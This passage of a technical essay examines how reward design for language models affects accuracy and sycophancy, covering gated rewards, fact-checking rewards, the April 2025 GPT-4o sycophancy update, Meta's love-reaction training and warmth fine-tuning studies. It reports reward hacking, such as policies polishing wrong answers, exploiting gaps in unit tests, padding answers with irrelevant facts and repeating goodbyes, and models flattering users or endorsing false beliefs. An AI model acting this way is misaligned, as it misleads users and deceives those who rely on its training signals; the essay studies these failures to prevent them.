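$$R_{\text{sum}} = c + 0.5\,s$$

A polished wrong answer with a style score of 4 earns 2.0, while a plain correct answer with a style score of 1 earns only 1.5. A gate reverses the order by multiplying instead of adding:

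$$R_{\text{gate}} = c\,(1 + 0.5\,s)$$

The wrong answer now earns 0 and the correct one stays at 1.5. Style still matters among correct answers, since a polished one would earn 3.0.

Another solution is to keep the sum but weight correctness more heavily. Style can add at most 2.0 points here, so any weight above 2 puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. The last column of the table shows what happens if the verifier also passes 10 per cent of wrong answers.

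| Rule | Plain correct answer | Polished wrong answer, perfect verifier | Polished wrong answer, average with 10% false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* + 0.5*s* | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3*c* + 0.5*s* | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| *c*(1 + 0.5*s*) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The gate and the larger weight rank answers in the same order but train the policy differently on hard questions. If all the policy's attempts are wrong, the gate gives each of them zero reward, while the weighted sum gives 2.0 to a polished one and 0.5 to a plain one, so the policy learns to polish its wrong answers.

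The gate also provides no guidance when every attempt fails, because an answer that is nearly right, a wild guess and an honest "I don't know" all earn 0. The policy therefore loses nothing by guessing. A developer could give a small fixed reward for admitting ignorance. With a perfect verifier and plain style, a reward of 0.3 would make guessing worthwhile only if the policy had more than a 20 per cent chance of being right.

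### When the verifier makes mistakes

If the verifier wrongly passes 10 per cent of polished wrong answers, the gate gives them an average reward of 0.3, still well below 1.5. The average would reach 1.5 only if the verifier passed half of them. But two problems don't show up in the average.

The verifier's mistakes may be predictable. Suppose a set of unit tests never includes large inputs. Every program that fails only on large inputs passes, so a polished program with this bug always scores 3.0, twice as much as the plain correct one. A policy that finds the gap during training can exploit it repeatedly.

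Random mistakes also matter more on hard questions, because when the policy can't yet answer a question, all of its reward comes from the verifier's errors. Many training methods, including the one Chen and colleagues used, sample a group of answers to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose a policy writes eight polished answers to a question and all are wrong. If the verifier passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one passes. If exactly one does, it receives a reward of 3.0 while the group averages 0.375, and training makes that wrong answer more likely.

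### Constraints and rankings

A constraint replaces the fixed weight with a target. For example, developers could maximise style on condition that at least 90 per cent of answers are correct. A common method is to maximise 0.5*s* + λ*c* and raise λ whenever correctness falls below the target. In the example above, the plain correct answer scores higher than the polished wrong one once λ exceeds 1.5. Developers no longer have to guess the weight, but the target applies only on average, so a policy could meet it by answering easy questions correctly and writing polished wrong answers to the rest.

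Ranking avoids weights. Developers sort the correct answers by style and place all the wrong ones below them as ties, and the ranking can then supply pairs for DPO. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses a softer version that rescales the reward model's scores separately for answers that pass the verifier and answers that fail. A failing answer can't score higher than a passing one, but differences within each group still affect training, so the policy can learn something even when every answer fails. The drawback, as with the heavily weighted sum, is that a reward model that favours polish will also favour it among the failing answers.

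In its final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 uses rule-based checks to score answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and reward models to score answers to general prompts. When a general prompt asks a factual question, the answer's score therefore still depends on learned preferences.

### Adding checks to a preference score

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines ArmoRM's preference score with separate checks for facts and for explicit instructions, such as a word limit. A language model first decides which checks a prompt needs. To check instructions, it writes a short program that tests whether the answer complies. To check facts, it lists the differences between two answers, gathers evidence on them and scores each answer 0 or 1. Checking only the differences requires far fewer searches than checking every claim.

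The final reward is a sum in which every weight is 1. Because of how ArmoRM scales its attributes and weights, the preference scores of two answers should rarely differ by a full point, so an answer that passes the factual check will usually outscore one that fails. In practice, the preference score probably matters mainly when both answers get the same verdict.

The system did much better than ArmoRM on the chat questions in RM-Bench.

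| Accuracy (%) | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o mini alone, as a judge | 60.5 | 15.0 |
| Combined system, using GPT-4o mini's own knowledge | 86.0 | 60.2 |
| Combined system, using web search | 84.2 | 59.7 |

The combined system beat both of its components, so the procedure itself must contribute. When Peng and colleagues replaced the factual check with a single overall score from GPT-4o mini, average accuracy fell from 73.1 to 54.0 per cent. However, RM-Bench suits this method because its pairs often differ by one planted error, which a list of differences tends to expose, whereas answers written independently differ in many harmless ways.

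Web search slightly lowered accuracy, possibly because it returned irrelevant material. The more accurate version therefore has no outside source of facts and relies on what GPT-4o mini learned in training. That may be enough for well-known facts, but the checker will miss any error that GPT-4o mini would also make.

The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with DPO on pairs of its own answers. When ArmoRM alone chose the pairs, accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.8 to 51.6 per cent. With the combined system, built this time on small open models, it rose only slightly, to 55.3 per cent. On TruthfulQA, the policy scored 48.5 per cent with the combined system and 44.4 per cent with ArmoRM alone. The combined system's advantage was less consistent when the training answers came from other models, and ArmoRM alone then led on TruthfulQA by 45.0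 to 44.1 per cent.

### Rewarding facts without rewarding short answers

A fact-checker can introduce its own style bias. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a policy can raise it by making fewer claims or, less obviously, by adding true claims that don't address the question. Chen and colleagues saw both. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

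Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

Here *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *F* is the number that the evidence supports. The first part rewards accuracy. The second rewards detail, but each additional fact adds less. The third adds μ if a language model rates the answer above one from the original policy. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

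Because the parts are added together, detail can still make up for errors. In a made-up example, a short answer makes nine claims, all true, and a long one makes 44, of which 36 are true. The first part of the formula gives them 0.90 and 0.80, respectively. If λ is 0.1, the second part adds 0.23 and 0.36, so the long answer scores higher, 1.16 to 1.13, despite its eight false claims. If λ is 0.05, the short answer scores higher. The weight on detail thus sets how many false claims the developer will accept in return for more true ones.

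On six tests of long factual answers, the trained policy's hallucination rate was on average 23.1 percentage points lower than the original policy's, and its answers contained 23 per cent more supported facts. An LLM judge preferred its answers at least as often as the original's, so the training did not seem to make answers less helpful. The researchers measured factuality with the original version of VeriScore rather than the faster version used in training. But both versions work in the same way, so a weakness they share could inflate the result.

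The researchers also trained a policy with DPO for comparison, and again had to control for length. True answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false claims, so DPO can learn to favour short answers instead of true ones. To prevent this, they used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10 per cent.

### Rewarding resistance to social pressure

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the evidence, is hard to judge by ratings because people often like being agreed with. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) avoids ratings by comparing the answers a model gives when pressed to agree and when not pressed.

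They built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group has a question, an opinion on it, and two pieces of evidence, one for the opinion and one against. The model first answers with each piece of evidence and no pressure. It then answers again after a user claims some degree of authority and asserts the opinion. A small classifier estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and the reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

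- **Pressure resistance** rewards an answer for not contradicting the unpressured answer to the same evidence.
- **Context fidelity** rewards it for being implied by that unpressured answer.
- **Position consistency** applies when the evidence opposes the user, and rewards the answer for taking the side of the evidence.
- **The agreement penalty** deducts reward for hedging or for endorsing the user's opinion.
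- **Factual correctness** applies only to mathematics and physics.

The factual correctness term has the same formula as context fidelity, so including it only gives context fidelity more weight in those subjects. The term measures agreement with the answer the model gives without pressure. If that answer is wrong, the reward favours repeating the mistake. Because the two pieces of evidence in a group support opposite positions, the reward can also favour a false answer to a question of fact when the prompt contains the false evidence.

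The method reduced sycophancy. In a test where the user suggests a wrong answer, a kind of pressure absent from training, the sycophancy rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 71.5 to 55.0 per cent, and four other models improved by similar amounts. All five still gave in more than half the time. On the researchers' own test, models already kept their position in 96.1 per cent of factual cases before training, and in 97.2 per cent after it.

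Mohsin and colleagues also removed one term at a time while training Llama-3.1. Removing the pressure resistance term raised the measured drift under pressure from 0.03 to 0.15, and removing the agreement penalty raised the agreement score from 0 to 0.29. The other measures changed little in both cases. This suggests that separate terms can control separate behaviours, but the measures closely mirror the terms and use the same classifier, so some of this effect was inevitable. The published results also need checking, since the trained Llama-3.1 has exactly the same four scores for factual questions as for opinion questions.

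### Advice and open questions

Many questions have no known answer. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, a fact-checker can test the answer's claims about tax rules or how many new firms fail, but not whether the risk is worth taking for this person. A rubric can go further by requiring questions about savings or dependants, but experts may disagree about what the rubric should include.

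A gate needs a rule for such questions, because style decides the whole reward if every answer passes, and the policy learns nothing if every answer fails. Mohsin and colleagues drop the correctness term on subjective questions and give its weight to pressure resistance, which rewards a model for sticking to its advice whether or not the advice is good. Chen and colleagues use an LLM judge to score relevance and general quality, so style can influence that part of the reward again.

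Developers could apply the gate only to claims they can check and leave the rest of the answer to raters or a judge. A pleasant tone could then no longer make up for a false statement about tax. But vague advice contains few claims that anyone can refute, so a policy could pass the gate by avoiding specifics, much as it can raise its factual accuracy by saying less. Developers would therefore also need to reward specific, useful detail, much of which can only be assessed by someone's judgement.

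## Whether user ratings can be limited to presentation

Users could judge the parts of an answer that no verifier can check, and an assistant with millions of users can collect their ratings cheaply. But a thumbs-up applies to the whole answer, including any errors the user missed. One proposal is to let user ratings affect only an answer's presentation (its length, format and tone) and use other sources to judge whether it is correct.

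### The proposal and the case for it

In its simplest form, the reward has two parts:

$$R(x,y) = C(x,y) + w\,S(x,y)$$

*C* is a correctness score from verifiers, experts or documents. *S* is a style score that a reward model learns from users' ratings, and *w* is the weight on *S*.

Keeping the two scores apart in a formula is easy, but the proposal also makes a demand on the trained policy. Suppose developers train one policy with *w* set to 0 and another with a positive *w*. The second may write shorter sentences or use fewer headings, but it should give any particular content just as often as the first:

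$$P_w(\text{content}\mid x) = P_0(\text{content}\mid x)$$

A looser version of the demand is that the second policy should be no less accurate than the first.

The argument for limiting user ratings to presentation is that users would rate only what they can judge. They can tell when a paragraph confused them or when they wanted a table. They often can't check the facts, which may be why they asked, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors even when looking for them. Hired raters are also an imperfect source of information about style. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that raters who follow a developer's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Rewarding correctness alone can also leave explanations unconvincing, as Wen and colleagues found.

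### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has used users' ratings to reward whole answers, not only their presentation. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

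Two changes to a reward can each be harmless alone but together make a flattering answer score higher than an honest correction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores the correction 1 point above the flattering answer, while a score based on thumbs ratings puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the thumbs score is added with a weight of 0.4, the correction still wins by 0.2. A second change that favours flattery by 0.3 would, on its own, leave the correction ahead by 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.1.

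Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. A trial that measures users' approval is unlikely to expose a fault that users approve of. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over it, even when user trials look good.

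### Training on love reactions

A study by Han and colleagues at Meta comes closer to the proposal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a love reaction, to an answer, and about 0.1 per cent of answers get one. The researchers collected a million rated answers, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict how likely an answer is to get a heart.

This model gave an answer with a heart a higher score than one without in about 85 per cent of cases. Its average scores for ten versions of Meta's assistant also correlated at 0.95 with changes in love reactions in live trials. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for tone and style.

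They then trained versions of Llama 3 70B with three rewards. Helpfulness, learned from hired annotators' choices, had a weight of 0.7, and safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight on love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
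| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a gain of 28 per cent means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. Based on the published confidence intervals, the true gain could be 19 to 37 per cent for the larger weight and 1 to 19 per cent for the smaller one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

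Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because helpfulness is a Bradley–Terry score, whose zero point is arbitrary. The differences in score are easier to interpret. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that people prefer the original version's answers about 52 per cent of the time when compared with answers from the version with the smaller weight, and about 56 per cent when compared with the version with the larger weight.

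Training mostly changed the tone of the answers, which became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by no more than 2 per cent. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The policy also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. With the larger weight, the policy sometimes said goodbye over and over, even in reply to gibberish. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reply like "Bye! Sending love!" ends the conversation and also sets its tone, so the reward changed both substance and style.

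The love reward also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. The study shows that a user signal can change tone strongly, but not whether factual accuracy stays the same, because the researchers did not report the trained policies' accuracy.

It is less clear how laboratories use such ratings in 2026. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, recommends checking preference data for cases where the preferred response agrees with the user but should have corrected them, and rebalancing the data before training. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained with new data on guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Neither source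 establishes how much weight a thumbs-up now has in training a commercial assistant.

### Rating the tone of an unwelcome answer

Suppose a user thinks he was right to skip a friend's wedding, and the assistant politely disagrees. If the app asks him to rate only the tone, he may call it cold, even though he would have found the same tone friendly in an answer that agreed with him. This would be a halo effect caused by the disagreement, and training on such ratings would lead the reward model to give higher style scores to answers that agree with the user.

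Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people prefer the more agreeable of two answers. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
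|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is justified because the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, however, people strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena rate answers to their own prompts, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers only imagined having written the requests. Going from low to high stakes raised the margin for the more agreeable answer from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This may be because people mind correction more when the problem is their own, as it is for Chatbot Arena visitors and for an assistant's users. But the datasets also differ in their claims, answers and instructions, any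 of which could explain the contrast.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which participants also preferred sycophantic models, even when the models gave bad advice. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) proposes that this happens because one reward mixes displeasure at wrong content with displeasure at social discomfort. All this evidence concerns overall preferences, so it shows that disagreement can lose an answer votes, but not how much it would lower a rating of tone alone.

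Even perfectly fair ratings of tone could change the content of a policy's answers, because good news is easier to deliver pleasantly than bad news. Suppose the kindest possible correction deserves 3 out of 4 for tone, and an answer that agrees with the user deserves 4. If tone has a weight of 0.1, agreeing adds 0.1 to the reward. At the exact optimum of the usual training objective, with a β of 0.05, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e*², or about 7.4. To reverse the effect, the correctness score must be more than 0.1 higher for the correction. Content therefore stays the same only if the policy can present every answer equally pleasantly, or if something else in the reward makes up the difference.

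### Claims carried by tone

"The tax office will accept this" and "The tax office will probably accept this" differ by one word, but readers use that word to judge how far to rely on the answer. Suppose an assistant is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time. A reader who takes the first sentence to mean 95 per cent certainty will expect five errors in 100 answers, when there will be about 30. If users prefer the firmer version, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest, a reward for tone will train the policy to overstate its confidence.

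An answer can mislead through emphasis even if every sentence in it is true. An answer about a medicine might put the benefits in bold at the top and mention a dangerous interaction in the last line. A checker that verifies each claim separately would give the same score to a version that starts with the warning. Length can similarly affect what readers learn, since a policy that learns to answer in three sentences also has to learn what to leave out.

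Bhattacharjee and colleagues include several of these features in their definition of sycophancy. An answer can endorse a false belief by hedging, by leaving out a relevant concern, by matching the user's certainty, or by treating two unequal positions as equal. A scorer that counts hedging as style would classify some of these endorsements as presentation.

Developers could respond by scoring confidence, emphasis and omissions as part of correctness instead of style. User ratings could then influence whether a model writes "probably" or "I expect so", but not whether it writes "probably" or "certainly". This would make the proposal safer but more limited, because user ratings would control only layout, vocabulary, formality, warmth and, as far as the content allows, length.

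### How training for warmth affects accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*). Letting users control warmth may therefore affect more than presentation, even though an assistant can give the same facts in a friendly or a neutral voice.

Researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion, and GPT-4o.

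The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

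What the user said about themselves also affected the gap.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The web page for the study *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing an "interesting response" to a heart attack. The friendly wording suggests that coughing might work.

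Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but after a correction for length, their errors still increased by 7.0 points on average. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so such tests could miss the problem, although the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test.

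For the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, and they made consistently fewer errors than the warm models. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not by itself explain the warm models' errors, at least in these three models.

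But the warm rewrites may have changed more than style. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. Someone who repeatedly validates feelings may easily start validating beliefs. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, and they acknowledge that the warm and cold versions may differ in other ways.

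### A dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the training conversations, not from warmth. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters. One version of the data kept the original answers, and another replaced them with warm rewrites. The table shows the three models' average change in accuracy, calculated from the published results.

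| Test | Original answers | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA (medical questions) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Warm rewriting added almost nothing to the loss of accuracy. So if a small model becomes less accurate after warmth training, that alone does not show that the warmth caused it.

The two studies can both be right, because their setups differ. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models, which may be less easily damaged, and used about a tenth as many conversations. They also used new cold answers rewritten by GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues' neutral version kept the old ChatGPT answers, which may have been worse examples to imitate. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write free answers,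 which give a friendly model more room to soften a correction.

Shi and colleagues' other experiments also suggest that tone matters for honesty. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Training three models on warm answers to these examples barely changed their TriviaQA and TruthfulQA scores. But their honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. When the tone varied by subject, with firm answers to users who were wrong and warm ones for emotional support, the MASK scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. GPT-4o wrote a separate set of answers for each tone, so their content may also have differed.

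They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, together with terms for length and response quality. Empathy improved, but factual recall and honesty got worse. This method is closer to training on users' ratings than imitation is, but the experiment was preliminary and used one small model and one training run.

OpenAI has described a clear, harmless case of a rewarded style spreading. In 2026, it found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. These words were especially common when users chose ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, but they began to appear elsewhere too. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that "later training can spread or reinforce" a rewarded style tic. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March, removed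 the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and still showed the habit. A slightly greater willingness to agree with sad users would be harder to search for than mentions of goblins.

### Asking only about style

The simplest safeguard is to replace the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a question such as "Was this answer easy to read?" This should discourage users from rating the conclusion, although a conclusion they dislike may still affect how they judge the wording.

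The choice of question probably matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related problem with LLM judges. They picked 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

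The effect is modest, even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. Still, it suggests that asking whether an answer was supportive is riskier than asking whether it was easy to follow. The experiment used language models as judges, so it doesn't show how users would respond to either question.

### Comparing rewrites with the same content

A stronger safeguard is to show users two versions of one answer that differ only in presentation. If the answer contradicts the user, both versions contradict him equally. Suppose that a user's liking for an answer is the sum of *c*, which depends on its content, and *s*, which depends on its presentation. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

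$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big((c+s_A)-(c+s_B)\big) = \sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

The user's annoyance at the content is part of *c* and cancels out.

Shi and colleagues collected human ratings on answers of this kind to validate their measures of empathy. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, one empathetic and one not, with similar length and content, and three to five people rated each answer. The raters used the scale very differently but generally agreed on which of the two answers was more empathetic. This shows that such comparisons are practical, at least with paid annotators and for one aspect of tone.

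The effect of content on reward cancels out only when people compare versions of the same answer. A reward model could give a bonus to every answer that agrees with the user and still predict these comparisons perfectly. Both versions would get the bonus, so it couldn't be detected or corrected from the ratings. During training, the policy writes answers with different content, and the bonus then favours agreement.

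Developers could avoid this by scoring each answer relative to a neutral rewrite of itself:

$$S'(x,y) = S(x,y) - S(x,y_{\text{neutral}})$$

Any bonus for the content now cancels out during policy training too. So does the advantage of good news, if a kinder style raises the scores of good and bad news by the same amount. The method requires an extra rewrite for every answer the policy samples, and it fails if the rewriting model changes the content. It also can't prevent the kind of change Ibrahim and colleagues found, because their training data already consisted of rewrites meant to preserve the content.

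### Limiting the weight of user ratings

Han and colleagues directly tested a lower weight on the love reward. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 removed about two-thirds of the gain in love reactions, but also nearly three-quarters of the loss in helpfulness. It also prevented the obvious repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was still almost three times as common as it was without the love reward.

A low weight protects correctness only where the error lowers the correctness score. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the error lowered that score so little that even a tiny bonus for style could have outweighed the penalty. The GPT-4o update also shows why limiting each reward separately isn't enough. Several small changes can together favour agreement, so developers need to limit their combined effect.

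Another option is to remove the preference for agreement from the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues tried this, with results that varied by model. Removing the direction for agreement reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B switched from the correct answer to a user's wrong suggestion, from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent on one set of questions. On mathematics problems, it raised the rate for an AllenAI model with eight billion parameters from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent.

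### Gating user ratings

Han and colleagues suggest counting love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect this to allow "bye" when a user is ready to leave and prevent it elsewhere, but they left testing this for future work.

Adding a gate would change their method more than it may seem. They gave each reward its own prompts, so on the prompts for love reactions, apparently nothing checked whether the answer most likely to get one was also helpful. The weights controlled how much each reward influenced training overall, whereas a gate would check that each answer was helpful before rewarding its style.

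Gating the style reward on accuracy might also reduce the damage from warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models only to imitate warm answers, without rewarding accuracy. With a gate, a warm answer would get the full style reward if it was accurate and no reward if it endorsed a false belief. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but consider it an open question whether this would preserve both.

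A gate offers little protection when questions have no known answer, as in conversations about feelings and relationships. Love reactions rose most in these conversations, and people in Chatbot Arena most favoured undeserved agreement there. A policy that learns to answer factual questions warmly and accurately may still learn to give undeserved approval to users' personal decisions, such as skipping a wedding.

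### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole proposal, with users rating only presentation, another source scoring correctness, and measurements of whether the policy's claims changed. Such a test could start from one model and train five policies:

| Policy | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | Correctness only |
| 2 | Correctness plus ordinary thumbs ratings |
| 3 | Correctness plus ratings of style alone |
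| 4 | Correctness plus ratings of rewrites with the same content, scored relative to a neutral version |
| 5 | The same as policy 4, with a gate |

All five policies should use the same prompts and amount of training, and each should be trained several times, because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs. Comparing policies 1 and 2 would show how much harm ordinary ratings do, and policies 3 to 5 would show which safeguards prevent it.

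The researchers would then collect free-form answers to new questions with known solutions. Some prompts would include a false belief, an expression of sadness, or both. Another language model would rewrite the answers in the same plain style so that tone didn't sway the experts, who would check the claims without knowing which policy had made them. The rewrites would have to preserve words such as "probably", because the experts would also compare stated confidence with how often the answers were right. They would also look for warnings that one policy gave and another left out. A separate group of users would rate the original answers for readability.

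The test also needs questions without known answers, such as requests for advice about a personal dispute. The researchers could write each dispute twice, once from each person's side. If the policy's answers support the user in both versions, they depend on who is asking rather than on the facts.

If policy 1 made errors on 20 per cent of questions, about 6,500 questions per policy would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points in the error rate, assuming the answers are independent. Detecting a rise as large as the average in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment would take only about 500 questions per policy. The proposal would pass if users found the answers from policy 3, 4 or 5 easier to read than those from policy 1, and the experts found no meaningful difference in errors, confidence, omissions or advice.
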